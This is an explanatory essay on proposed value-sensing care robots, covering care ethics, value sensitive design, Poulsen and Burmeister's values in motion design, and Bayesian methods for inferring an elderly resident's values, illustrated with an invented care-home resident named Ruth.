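# Value-sensing care robots: acting on a person's values within duty of care, professional ethics and law

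## What is a value-sensing care robot?

A care robot is a machine that takes over one or more functions of a human carer, such as bringing medicine, lifting someone out of bed or keeping them company. A value-sensing care robot is a proposed kind that would also work out what the person it looks after cares about, such as privacy or company, and adjust its behaviour while it is working. It would adjust only within limits that people set beforehand to reflect duty of care (the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people one's conduct foreseeably affects), the ethics of the caring professions and the wider law. Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister of Charles Sturt University in Australia laid out an early version in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots* (2019). Their later work calls the method for designing such robots values in motion design. The proposal draws on dementia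 care, moral philosophy and a school of computer design, and most of it has not yet been built.

### Ruth's closed door

Ruth is 78 and lives in a care home. She has diabetes and mild memory loss, and a robot brings her evening tablets. Tonight it finds her door closed. It can knock and wait, go in, or call a carer.

If Ruth values her privacy, the robot should knock, because she may be half dressed, and a robot coming in unasked would upset her far more than a short delay with her tablets. If she likes people to drop in and has always told staff to come straight through, it should go in. A knock would be too formal for her, and with her poor memory she may not connect it with her tablets. If she loves company but would be mortified if a robot saw her undressed, the robot can call a carer she knows, who can visit her and handle any embarrassment. But if she most values managing on her own,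 calling a carer just because her door is closed is the only clearly wrong choice.

The door, the tablets and the diagnosis are the same in every version. Only Ruth's values differ.

Ruth is invented, but her case follows a scenario that Poulsen and Burmeister put to experts and survey respondents in 2017. A nursing-home patient has woken late for medicine and is getting out of bed partly dressed, but the robot cannot know this. The robot knocks if the patient puts privacy first. It also knocks if the patient puts independence first, after considering and rejecting a call to a human carer. If the patient ranks social connectedness at the top and privacy and dignity near the bottom, it enters without knocking. Poulsen and Burmeister expect that if this last patient had ranked privacy or dignity higher, the robot would have knocked or sent in a carer or another resident. The goal is always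 the patient's wellbeing, so the medicine still has to be delivered, and the ranking affects only how.

From the corridor, a robot may be unable to tell whether Ruth is napping or has collapsed, which is a risk for a diabetic resident. If she has collapsed, a robot that kept knocking because she likes her privacy would be failing her badly. The proposal therefore has two parts, adapting to a person's values and limiting that adaptation, and neither makes sense without the other.

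### Good care and the individual

The first half has a long history in nursing as person-centred care, which is shaped around someone's history, preferences and values as well as their condition. The British psychologist Tom Kitwood developed its best-known form in his work on dementia, especially his 1997 book *Dementia Reconsidered*. Kitwood objected to care that attended to the disease and lost sight of the person. He argued that how someone with dementia fares depends on how other people treat them as well as on the damage to the brain, and that being a person depends partly on receiving recognition, respect and trust from others. In practice, carers learn a resident's biography and habits and plan around them. For example, a carer who knows Ruth's diagnosis can expect that she may forget her tablets, but has to know something about Ruth to see how she would like to be reminded.

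Care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy, gives a more theoretical reason for the same attention to the individual. It starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities, whereas most moral theories start from duties or consequences. Poulsen and Burmeister take from this literature the claim that good care is "determinative in practice", meaning that a carer works out what good care requires while caring for a particular person and cannot derive it from a theory beforehand. In their example, a nurse who believes in a duty to help others still has to work out at the bedside when to help, how, how much, and whom to help first.

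One could reply that the nurse is still applying a principle, but using judgement to do it. Poulsen and Burmeister themselves accept that the law requires carers to keep patients safe, and that carers may decide only how to do so. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher who works on the ethics of robots, has a milder reading of care ethics, in which analysis begins with relationships and responsibilities and people must then weigh both duties and consequences. This milder reading is enough for the robot proposal, which needs only the premise that no instruction written in advance will give the right choice between knocking, entering and calling a carer for every resident on the corridor. Ruth's case strongly supports that premise.

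Care ethics also offers a way to take a piece of care apart. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides it into four stages, and van Wynsberghe pairs each with a value for judging how well it goes:

| Stage | What happens | Value | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone recognises a need | Attentiveness | Noticing that the tablets are due and the door is closed |
| Caring for | Someone takes responsibility for meeting it | Responsibility | Making sure that somebody follows the matter up |
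| Care giving | Someone does the physical work | Competence | Delivering the right tablets in a way she can manage |
| Care receiving | Carer and recipient find out whether the care met the need | Reciprocity | Seeing how Ruth responds, and changing course if she objects |

A tablet dispenser on wheels could do fairly well in the third row but nothing in the others. The fourth row is the most demanding for a machine because Ruth has an active part in it, with her reaction serving as evidence of whether the care was any good.

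### Value sensitive design and its care-centred version

In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for computer systems from the 1990s, designers identify the values of everyone a technology affects and design for those values throughout the process. The approach rests on the view that technology is not morally neutral. A microphone that lets Ruth's robot hear a fall also lets it record her phone calls, so whoever fits the microphone has traded some of her privacy for some of her safety, even if they didn't think of it that way. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* describes the approach as treating moral and social values as "non-functional requirements", the engineering term for demands on how a system should do its job rather than what the job is.

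With this method, designers can interview every resident, nurse and relative and list their values, but still not know which of those values ought to count. Van Wynsberghe, who credits this criticism to the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, answers it with care ethics. Her care-centred value sensitive design, introduced in 2012, uses Tronto's four values as the standard for a good care robot.

Designers who follow it begin with the existing care. They record the setting, the practice (lifting, bathing, a medicine round), the people involved and how each of the four values shows up. They then describe the robot and its capabilities, describe the practice again with the robot in it, compare the two descriptions of the practice and make recommendations. For Ruth's tablets, someone would have to follow the evening round and might notice that the nurse who hands them over also sees whether Ruth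 has eaten and whether she seems more muddled than yesterday. A robot that only delivers tablets would keep the competence but lose much of the attentiveness. Designers can make the comparison for a planned or finished robot, although late in development there may be room for only small changes.

Poulsen and Burmeister build on this method but also criticize it. They write that designers are making value trade-offs they shouldn't be making, and that the method gives a robot no procedure for settling such trade-offs once it is working with someone. For example, a designer who has never met Ruth decides that the robot will always knock. That suits a private resident, but a sociable one gets worse service for as long as the robot is in use, and nobody on the corridor can do much to change it.

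The second part of the complaint is accurate, but it describes a choice more than an oversight. Van Wynsberghe is concerned with the ethics of designers, users, regulators and policy makers, expressly not with the ethics of the robot, and she doubts that a robot can be a moral agent at all. The first part is harder to assess. If carer and patient work out between them what good care is, the designer is not in a position to decide it. To conclude that the robot is, one must also assume, as Poulsen and Burmeister do, that its interactions with its user are enough like a caring relationship to produce good decisions.

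*From care practices to speculative vignettes* notes that the care-centred method was widely praised, but that no known empirical study had followed it. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, Landuyt (2026) has since applied the method at a commercial robotics company, to software that steers a robot called Tiago around people. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the care values differently. Later, 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, compared ways for the robot to move, and the same behaviour was judged differently in different care settings.

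That last result supports Poulsen and Burmeister's argument, because it implies that a setting designers fix once will be wrong somewhere. But Landuyt drew a different lesson, and the thesis gives engineers tools for turning values into technical constraints and for recording technical trade-offs as ethical decisions when they would otherwise be left as unexamined defaults. The finding, which comes from one navigation module at one firm, is therefore compatible with helping designers do better as well as with making robots more adaptive.

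### From the attentive framework to values in motion design

In the 2019 version of their proposal, Poulsen and Burmeister call their design the attentive framework and a robot built to it an Attento. They feared that robots designed around the wishes of a few companies and sample groups would turn care of the elderly into "elderly management". They therefore proposed moving some trade-offs from design into run time, the period when the robot is operating with a user. Some values ("intrinsic") would stay fixed by design, and others ("extrinsic") would be adjustable. For the adjustable values, the robot would keep a value priority list, a ranking for each person that it consults when choosing an action. It would check the list from time to time with the patient, the family or guardian and other carers. Poulsen and Burmeister thought designers should still set some things that could be made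 adjustable, such as the speed at which a robot's arm moves.

They also thought the robot would need "functional" consciousness, meaning the ability to take in a situation and reason about it, but not necessarily to have experiences. They reasoned that a machine given only the goal of good care might interpret that as avoiding harm and keep patients in bed to prevent falls, whereas a conscious one would understand what the goal implies. An existing software model called LIDA was sufficient in their view, although its makers had implemented only part of the underlying psychological theory. They called the whole framework "purely theoretical". The 2017 respondents judged written scenarios without encountering a robot.

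A year later, Poulsen, Fosch-Villaronga and Burmeister (2020), in *Cybersecurity, value sensing robots for LGBTIQ+ elderly*, suggested robots that make "person-centred, value-driven decisions in situ" within a framework that guarantees compliance with duty of care, professional ethics and law. "Value-driven" means that the robot explicitly uses values to govern its actions. A robot that knocks only because its manufacturer prefers it would not qualify. "In situ" means that the robot makes these decisions on the spot, while caring for a particular user. It adapts to the values of the user's community as well as the user's own, but only when doing so is safe under the framework's definition of safety.

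The definition no longer includes consciousness. This seems an improvement, because nobody knows how to check whether Ruth's robot is conscious, whereas a carer can check whether it knocked and whether Ruth wanted it to.

In values in motion design, designers first build a basic framework from professional ethics, healthcare law, design standards and duty of care, and write these fixed values into the robot. They then study what the intended users and their community care about, and use the findings to choose preliminary settings for the adjustable values ("instrumental" ones, in the 2020 wording). The robot starts from those settings and revises them as it deals with the individual, always within the limits of the fixed values. Ruth's robot might knock by default at first, because most residents in the designers' study preferred it, and stop after a few weeks with her, but it could not stop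 responding to emergencies.

The 2019 paper dealt with nursing-home patients in general. The 2020 work added the community step and concerns older lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other queer people, many of whom have met discrimination in care. *Value sensing robots* (2020) presents the approach as a way to supply the account of good care that value sensitive design lacks. It names three values that matter to this group in relation to social robots: connection with their own community, social connectedness more broadly, and receiving no special attention in care. The first and third can conflict, since a robot that keeps steering a gay man towards gay social groups is paying him special attention. When Poulsen and colleagues interviewed older people about aged care, social robots and loneliness, some wanted to be surrounded by their community and a few wanted no link to it. The method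 lets the robot revise the community values, presumably because they can only be a first guess about the person.

The same paper gives a worked example of an adjustable value serving a fixed one. An older person who has not come out uses a robot for video calls. A hacker intercepts the video, learns of the person's sexual orientation and tries to call with a blackmail threat. The robot has inferred from earlier conversations that its user distrusts internet-connected machines, so it lets only trusted contacts start a call, checks faces and blocks the hacker. Attention to trust, which matters to this user in particular, improves security, which matters for everyone. However, the hacker already has the video by the time the robot blocks the call. Only ordinary security engineering would have prevented that, so sensing values can improve on a sound framework but can't replace one.

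### Care robots in late 2026

Most of the care robots that made the news in 2026 talk, remind and entertain. Social robots are now established in some German care facilities, where they chat with residents and remind them to take their medicine, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). Li, Chen and Yu's *How large is China’s companion robot market?* (2026) describes robots at a Shenzhen nursing home that recite poems, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess. Some US states subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes, according to Sweatman's *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (2026). The news about robots that give closer physical help is mainly of trials and plans. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) covers an October forum where a Cornell University researcher presented a month-long trial of a feeding robot in a home, and a South Korean official promised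 to move step by step from pilot projects to supplying care robots. Speakers also presented a survey of 104 people aged 65 and over. Safety checks in the bathroom were the most wanted single use, at 32.7%, while 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, so real users are likely to face the same conflict between safety and privacy that arises at Ruth's door.

The existing robot most like Ruth's may be Robbie, a wheeled Stretch 4 that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian, who is 59, has dementia and a brain injury. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that Robbie rolls out several times a day to remind him about medication, nudge him to eat or drink, and ask whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. This is useful and fairly respectful,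 since he gets to answer, but the question only covers what he wants at that moment. The report doesn't mention a ranking of what he cares about that would carry over to later decisions, or a framework of professional and legal duties that would govern its use. No documented robot is known to have both.

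## Which values should be fixed in advance and which left to the person?

Before building a robot with both a ranking and a framework, someone has to decide which values belong in each. If too much goes into the framework, Ruth gets the same treatment as everyone else on the corridor. But a robot with too little in its framework might leave her lying on the floor because it has learned how much she likes her privacy.

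Poulsen and colleagues sort values by where they come from. The codes, laws and standards behind the fixed values belong to applied ethics, because a profession or a society has already worked them out. The adjustable values belong to descriptive ethics, the study of what people actually care about, so designers have to ask people about them. A designer can learn from a nursing code that Ruth must get help in an emergency, but not whether she likes to chat while she takes her tablets.

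Poulsen and Burmeister use bathing as their example. Hygiene, safety and privacy are fixed because they are part of what a bath should achieve. Independence, social connectedness and quietness are adjustable because they concern how the person prefers to bathe. One resident might want to wash herself and have the robot pass the soap, while her neighbour might prefer to be washed and talk about football, but both should end up clean and unhurt, and have their privacy protected.

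Their other example, the speed of a robot's arm, is meant to show that designers must fix some adjustable values too. An arm that learned to hurry because Ruth is impatient could bruise her. But that only justifies fixing a maximum speed. Below the maximum, Ruth could reasonably have a slower arm than her neighbour if sudden movements startle her.

### Two distinctions in one

The scheme does not classify values consistently. Privacy is fixed during bathing, but in the medicine scenario a sample patient ranks it in the second-lowest category, alongside consent, with dignity lowest. Freedom is on the 2019 list of fixed values, while autonomy, which is hard to tell apart from it, is open to ranking. Trust is fixed in 2019 but adjustable in the 2020 hacker example. Burmeister (2022), in *Tackling Loneliness in Diverse Communities*, returns dignity to the values that should not change, which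 include safety.

A partial defence is Poulsen and Burmeister's view that each care practice has its own fixed values, so privacy could be essential to a bath and optional when a robot brings tablets. That seems right about privacy, since being naked in front of a stranger is much worse than being interrupted while reading. It doesn't help with consent, because a resident who doesn't much mind whether the robot asks first has expressed a preference about manners, not agreed to whatever the robot does next.

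The deeper trouble is with the labels. Poulsen and Burmeister define "intrinsic" values as ends and "extrinsic" ones as means to those ends, which is roughly how philosophers use the words. They then use the same line to decide what a robot may alter at run time. These are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

| | The robot may not alter it | The robot may adapt it to Ruth |
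|---|---|---|
| **Valued for its own sake** | Her life | Her independence |
| **Valued as a means** | A maximum arm speed | Quiet during her bath |

Independence is a difficult case. Ruth may want to manage on her own for its own sake, whether or not it makes her healthier or happier. By the definition, her independence is then intrinsic, and the robot should uphold it whatever anyone prefers. But that rule would be bad for a neighbour who is glad to let someone else do the washing.

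*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) avoids this problem by adopting the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view of value. Scanlon argued that to call something good is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to treat it in certain ways. A designer who accepts this only needs to ask what reasons Ruth has for wanting to manage alone and what reasons anyone could have for overriding her, without settling whether independence is an end in itself.

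### Can Ruth give up her dignity?

"Dignity" can mean a person's equal standing, which carers owe to every resident whatever she prefers. It can also mean her own sense of what is fitting, such as whether she minds being seen in her nightdress. If dignity is adjustable, Ruth can apparently rank it last and have the robot act accordingly, which sounds alarming partly because the word has both meanings. An aged-care coordinator quoted by Burmeister similarly says that everyone is due the same dignity and respect but that the service has to differ, and that nobody expects a vegetarian to eat meat for the sake of equal treatment.

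Ruth can relax her sense of what is fitting as much as she likes, for example about her nightdress. Her equal standing should be fixed in advance, because a low ranking for dignity among her values would not excuse a carer who humiliated her.

Even with the milder meaning, a ranking can permit more than the person intended. Suppose Ruth says she would rather have surprise visitors than worry about being decent, and the robot moves dignity to the bottom of her list and company to the top. A week later a friend arrives while she is on the toilet. The ranking favours letting the friend in, but Ruth was thinking of being seen in her nightdress when she answered, and nobody had asked her about visitors when she was on the toilet.

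Poulsen and Burmeister partly anticipate this. They note that people understand dignity differently, and they want the robot to respect each patient's own interpretation. Respondents to their 2017 survey also disagreed about a robot that put dignity first. But a person's interpretation of dignity includes much more than its place on a list of values. For dignity at least, the robot would need to know which exposures Ruth doesn't mind, and should avoid the rest until she says otherwise.

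### What people say they value

So far the lists have come from researchers. The European project ACCOMPANY, which developed a robot companion for older people living at home, also began with a list drawn up by ethicists, but then tried it out on potential users. Draper and Sorell (2014), in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, define its six values roughly as follows:

- **Autonomy:** being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
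- **Independence:** being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- **Enablement:** having the means to achieve one's goals and choices.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- **Privacy:** being able to get on with one's plans without being watched.
- **Social connectedness:** seeing or speaking to friends and family regularly, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

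Autonomy is the organising value, so the person's own choice has priority when the other values conflict. The project wanted older people to run their lives as other adults do for as long as possible. It is useful to separate autonomy from independence because the two can conflict. Someone who has the robot fetch every drink exercises her autonomy, but she may lose the ability to fetch drinks herself. Abbo and colleagues, who reviewed 43 papers on human-robot interaction, initially filed independence under autonomy, which makes this conflict harder to see.

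Safety from serious harm ranks almost as high. Draper and Sorell think nothing is likely to outweigh a threat to life. They also give great weight to incapacitating harm, even when the person has chosen the risk, because such harm makes her more dependent and may leave her with fewer choices afterwards. Some limits on Ruth's choices can therefore be defended as a way to protect her ability to make choices later.

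Older people, informal carers and professional carers then discussed four scenarios in focus groups. Apart from some remarks about cost, they raised no entirely new values, and they mostly sided with the older person. Draper and Sorell concluded that the framework needed to be put into practice more than revised. The results are encouraging but support the framework fairly weakly, because the scenarios were written to bring out conflicts among its six values. The participants also thought of the robot as a servant, a carer or an appliance depending on which conclusion they wanted to reach. The discussions did not settle whether enablement is valuable in itself or just a useful feature of a robot, so potential users may be no clearer than philosophers about which values are ends.

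The focus groups suggested an option that the fixed/adjustable scheme leaves out. Some participants assumed that the robot would arrive under an agreement, and Draper and Sorell develop this into a proposal. A person could agree at the start that the robot will help her do things but won't do them for her, knowing that on some afternoons she would rather it just brought the tea. She would then have fixed the value in advance herself. The ACCOMPANY framework is meant for people without cognitive impairment, so given Ruth's memory loss, someone would have to make sure she understood the agreement, and perhaps go over it with her again later.

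*Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* points out that lists prepared in advance capture values widely believed to be important but may miss those specific to a setting. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, combined a prepared list with open questions to study a nursing home robot meant to find residents, remind them about therapy and walk them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they first said in their own words what mattered at each step, then picked three from a set of 14 value cards. Some also took part in focus groups.

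Participants raised all 14 values on the cards and eight others, including individuality, efficiency and humour. Zhong and Schmiedel arranged most of the 22 under five core values: safety, autonomy, privacy, care and trust. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They mentioned autonomy much less, but Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the task may explain this, because autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused to go to therapy, whereas she could fall at any point on the way. The low count therefore seems to be weak evidence against ACCOMPANY's ordering, since how often people mention a value is a poor guide to how much it should count when it does come up.

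The best evidence for Ruth's purposes is that two of the residents disagreed about how the robot should enter. One thought it should knock, come in and briefly explain why it was there, while the other said it should not enter without permission. Both lived in the same home and were talking about the same robot. A designer who wrote "privacy" into the framework would still have to choose between their views.

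It also matters who ranks the values. Kim, Park and Ryu (2022), in *Social Values of Care Robots*, collected values from 24 care recipients and caregivers, then had 13 experts in care services and the robot industry rank them. The experts ranked the autonomy and needs of care recipients among the lowest priorities, along with cost and organisational innovation. They were weighing the benefits of care robots to society, not deciding how a robot should treat a particular person, so the result doesn't contradict ACCOMPANY. Still, a company that used such a ranking in its framework would have put Ruth's choices near the bottom before she had met the robot.

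### How far does a community predict a person?

Values in motion design is meant to avoid this by studying the user's community first. *Value sensitive design of social robots* (2025) reports 33 interviews with LGBT+ older adults, people who provide health or ageing services, and robot experts. The interviews yielded 16 values, grouped into care values, social values and community values.

Asking the community seems to change the list of values. In his 2022 talk, which drew on research with the same kinds of participants, Burmeister said the key values for engineers and health professionals were health and wellbeing, cultural and physical safety, privacy, social connectedness and dignity. For the LGBT+ elders, they were safe spaces, advocacy, companionship, independence, respect and openness. No item appears on both lists, though some are close. A robot set up only from the professionals'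 list might be good at preventing falls but have no guidance on standing up for someone a care worker has insulted.

The community list is still only a rough guide to any one member. Some of the 17 older people whom Poulsen and colleagues interviewed wanted some LGBTIQ+ company but also valued friendships outside the community. Burmeister recommends that a chat robot avoid topics that draw attention to differences between social groups, but also that it encourage people to explore their gender identity. A user could easily welcome one and be annoyed by the other.

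This is good evidence for letting the robot revise its starting settings. However, the participants were talking to researchers, so it does not show that a robot can tell which kind of user it has met.

### The same word in two trades

People who agree on the fixed values might still mean different things by them. Landuyt's interviews with engineers and caregivers include several examples. For the nurses, attentiveness meant reading a patient's body and noticing what she hadn't said, while for the engineers it meant a sensor detecting something, such as a patient leaving the bed. The nurses associated responsibility with reducing people's work, and the engineers associated it with who would be liable if the robot failed. The nurses considered a robot competent if patients trusted it enough to walk behind it, whereas the engineers considered it competent if it completed the task.

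The two groups disagreed even more about reciprocity, the give and take between carer and patient. One nurse preferred care that included the coffee, while an engineer thought something like that would be very nice to have but secondary.

Landuyt reports these meanings from one project, whose core engineering team had only four members, and does not claim that nurses and engineers everywhere share them. But if the framework for Ruth's robot says "be attentive", the engineers could fit a bed sensor and consider the requirement met, while the nurses would think the work had not yet begun.

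What a value means also depends on the setting. Hospital robots normally have to be quiet so that patients can rest, but one roboticist told Landuyt that noise often matters little in homes for the elderly, because so many residents are hard of hearing. When Landuyt compared two ways for a robot to move, people in the hospital setting preferred the robot that kept predictably to its lane, while people in the care-home setting preferred the one that gave way. People in the care-home setting saw the first robot's habit of stopping and waiting as a failure to respond to them. In an emergency scenario, people in both settings mostly preferred the robot that gave way.

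Landuyt also found a value that had been fixed without discussion. The project's inherited software gave a weight of 11 to staying on one side when passing a person and a weight of 2 to making progress towards the destination. Landuyt reads this as valuing politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency, although the ratio is only suggestive because the two terms measure different things. Changing the weights meant rewriting the source code, and a caregiver would not have known they existed. Designers who carefully list the values they want to fix may therefore fix others by accident.

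### A test for sorting

This suggests sorting the particular things the robot might do rather than sorting values, since there is no good answer to whether a value such as privacy is fixed. We can answer a more specific question, such as whether the robot may learn to enter Ruth's room without knocking. It helps to ask who could be harmed, whether the harm can be undone, and whether Ruth may lawfully waive the protection.

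The robot can learn Ruth's preference from experience, and correct its mistakes, if only she is affected, the harm is slight or easily put right, and she is entitled to waive the protection. The protection should be fixed in advance if other people could be seriously harmed or the law doesn't let her waive it. The remaining choices are hers to make but could go badly and permanently wrong. She should be able to make them, but explicitly and with a person, because a robot's guess from her past behaviour is too weak a basis for them.

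| What the robot might do | Who could be harmed? | Can it be undone? | May Ruth waive the protection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk during her bath | Ruth, slightly | Yes | Yes | The robot may learn it |
| Enter without knocking | Ruth, through embarrassment | Mostly | Yes | The robot may learn it |
| Wait before reporting a fall | Ruth, and whoever looks after her | Perhaps not | Within limits | Ruth sets the delay with a carer |
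| Tell other residents her daughter's news | Her daughter | No | No, it is her daughter's | Fixed: it doesn't |
| Move its arm faster than the safe maximum | Ruth and anyone nearby | Perhaps not | No | Fixed: it doesn't |

The fall alert follows what most of the ACCOMPANY participants wanted. The user could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and whom it alerted, but could not stop it from alerting someone. That one setting involves safety, privacy and autonomy, so it could not have come from fixing some values entirely and leaving others to the user. The row about Ruth's daughter comes from the nursing-home study. Residents seemed willing to let the robot use their life stories for small talk, but all three relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. Zhong and Schmiedel treat this as a matter of the relatives' own privacy, which a resident can't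 waive for them.

On its own, the test might fix too many values in advance, because a nervous care home can find a possible harm in almost anything. A useful check from Draper and Sorell is whether the restriction could be justified to an autonomous middle-aged adult. A maximum arm speed passes easily, but a rule that Ruth must keep her door open all day in case she falls does not.

The answers also depend on the resident. Ruth can laugh off being caught in her nightdress. A gay man who has never told the other residents, and who keeps a photograph of his late partner by the bed, could be outed if the robot came in with a visitor, and no apology could undo that. For him, whether to enter without knocking is a choice the robot should not guess. The interviews by Poulsen and colleagues contain a good deal about this kind of fear, and a criticism of open-door policies that let staff walk in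 with little warning. A designer who had never spoken to anyone like him would probably have treated knocking as a harmless preference.

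## How can a robot find out what a person values?

The most direct way for a robot to learn whether Ruth minds it coming in unannounced is to ask her. Poulsen and Burmeister start there too. Their 2019 design includes an "affirmation of values" process, which keeps each patient's value priority list up to date in four stages:

1. The robot asks the patient or her guardian about her values.
2. It listens to what they tell it of their own accord.
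3. It confers with her other carers.
4. It checks its own understanding of her values.

Consulting several sources helps because they can disagree. Ruth might say she loves visitors, while the night carer knows she says so to be polite. But consulting people can also reveal private information. A robot that asks the day staff whether a resident would like to meet other gay men has told them that he is gay, which he may have kept from them for years.

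The fourth stage is the vaguest. If the robot compares its list only with its own earlier interpretation, it will tend to confirm its mistakes. It needs fresh evidence, most obviously from watching what Ruth does. None of the four stages mentions watching her, but Poulsen and Burmeister seem to assume it, because the scenarios they gave their experts describe a ranking "observed" by the robot.

Two of the four experts thought the robot could overdo the process. The computer scientist warned that it might become "insufferable" if it constantly checked its interpretation with the patient, and the computer ethicist warned that it might be "too sensitive" about re-ordering the list. All four also worried about how fast it would adapt to a new patient, or to one who changed her mind. Asking Ruth every evening would let the robot notice a change quickly but would irritate her, and asking once a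 year would leave it relying on answers up to a year old. Asking only on the day she moves in wouldn't be enough, because personality and values can change as dementia progresses. Such changes also raise the question of whether her earlier or her present wishes should count.

### Learning from what Ruth does

A robot could ask less often if it also learned from behaviour. Researchers usually approach this by working backwards: they suppose that Ruth acts on her values, and look for the values that would make her actions likely. Since nobody acts on their values perfectly, the standard model treats choice as noisy. The probability that she takes an action rises exponentially with what the action is worth to her:

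P(action) = exp(β × worth of that action) ÷ sum of exp(β × worth) over all the actions open to her

The number β measures how reliably a person chooses the option she values most. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses that option. With two options, her chance of choosing each one depends only on β and the difference in how much she values them.

Suppose Ruth can either ask the robot to wait outside or let it in, and β is 1. If she ranks privacy above company, having it wait might be worth 1.39 units more to her than letting it in. The exponential of 1.39 is about 4, so she is four times as likely to ask it to wait as to let it in, and the probability that she asks it to wait is 0.8. If she ranks company above privacy, letting it in might be worth 0.85 units more, and that probability falls to 0.3. These figures are invented, and a real robot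 would need data about people to estimate them.

The robot can now learn from her using Bayes' rule, which says how much to change a belief in the light of new evidence. It starts with no idea which value she ranks higher, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Then she asks it to wait. The new probability that she puts privacy first is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

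If she asks again the next evening, the same calculation, starting from 0.73, gives 0.88. The robot began with no idea what she valued, and after two polite requests it can make a fairly confident guess without having asked her anything.

Now suppose that Ruth was undressed the first time. Almost anyone would ask a visitor to wait, so the probability that she asks is more like 0.9 if she puts privacy first and 0.8 if she puts company first. The robot's belief that she puts privacy first should rise only to 0.53. She has said the same words in the same tone, but in this context they are very weak evidence of what she values. The robot would need more than eight such requests to learn as much as it would from one made when she was fully dressed.

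In Poulsen and Burmeister's scenario, the robot doesn't know that the patient is half dressed. A robot that never considered the possibility would jump to 0.73. A robot that thought Ruth was as likely to be undressed as not would average the two cases and arrive at about 0.61. So a robot can allow for context it cannot see, but doing so makes it learn more slowly. To learn faster, it would have to know more about what happens behind the door, where Ruth most wants to be left alone.

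The robot's starting belief also matters. In values in motion design, it comes from studying the user's community. Suppose most residents like the robot to knock, so it starts out 90% sure that Ruth puts privacy first. When she calls it straight in, its belief drops to 72%, and it falls below 50% only after a second invitation. That delay seems acceptable for a sociable resident, but it could be much longer if the evidence were less consistent or the starting belief more lopsided.

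A robot that runs on a ready-made AI model may also start with biases that nobody chose. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten vision-language models (AI models that take in images and text) more than 8,000 computer-generated household scenes and asked each to pick the robot's most appropriate action. The models tended to pick actions that favoured safety or fitted in with people's routines, and to pass over those that protected privacy. For a user who values privacy, the effect would be much the same as if the robot had a mistaken belief about them.

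### Corrections

People tell a robot most about what they want when they correct it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) looks at when someone steps in as well as what they change. It turns the timing into comparisons between robot behaviours and uses those to estimate what the person values. For example, if Ruth lets the robot come as far as the armchair before sending it back, she could probably tolerate it there but not at the bedside, though she may also have been slow to notice it.

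Words can clarify an ambiguous gesture. A person who pushes the robot's arm away might mean "slower" or "not so close", and the robot should learn something different in each case. In a study with non-experts, *QuickLAP* (2025) combined spoken and physical corrections, and estimated people's preferences with significantly less error than methods that used only one of the two. Participants also found it easier to understand than the method that used physical corrections alone, although not significantly easier to use. A resident who has arthritis or struggles to find words may be able to give only one kind of correction.

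### Choices, preferences and values

When Ruth asks the robot to wait, she is making a choice. That choice usually reflects a preference, in this case for having the robot outside rather than in the room. A value, such as privacy, is something she considers important across many situations, and it explains why she has the preference.

Different values can produce the same preference. Ruth might want the robot to stay outside because she values her privacy, because she dislikes robots, or because she wants to get dressed without help. The robot should wait outside in each case, but the reason matters when a nurse comes instead. If Ruth values her privacy, the nurse should wait too, but if she only dislikes robots, the nurse should go straight in.

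The worked example allowed for just two explanations, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the explanations that designers have supplied. If dislike of robots isn't one of them, the robot will treat every request to wait as evidence that the person values privacy. Designers can add more explanations, but then the robot needs more evidence to tell them apart.

A person's choices may reveal little about her values. She may eat porridge every morning only because the kitchen has always brought it. She may skip the singing group because her hip hurts, even though she values company highly. Low expectations can also affect her choices, and they are harder to spot. If she has never been offered a trip to the garden, she may stop asking for one and then stop wanting one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and a robot that acted on it would help to keep her indoors.

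A robot can badly misjudge a person's values if she is afraid of staff. Suppose a carer once snapped at Ruth for keeping people waiting, and she now calls "come in" almost every time, with a probability of 0.9 if she puts privacy first and 0.95 if she puts company first. Her call is then almost no evidence of which she puts first. A robot unaware of the incident would still use the ordinary figures, 0.2 and 0.7. After five evenings of hearing "come in", it would put the chance that she ranks privacy first at 0.2%, when the evidence supports about 43%, and more of the same data would make it more confident in its mistake.

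The robot might get a better idea of what Ruth values by comparing evenings when different carers are on duty. Having someone she trusts ask her would probably work even better, which is a good reason to keep the first three stages of the affirmation process however much the robot's inference improves.

### How well do current systems do?

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of reading individual people's values. Twenty people had ordinary text chats with a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-question survey covering 19 values. Its predictions matched the person's answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time.

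That is better than chance, but by less than it sounds. Someone guessing at random would be exactly right one time in six, and within one point a third to half the time, depending on the true answer. The model did best on values such as achievement, which these young and ambitious participants talked about a lot. It tended to underestimate tradition, which could matter more in a care home.

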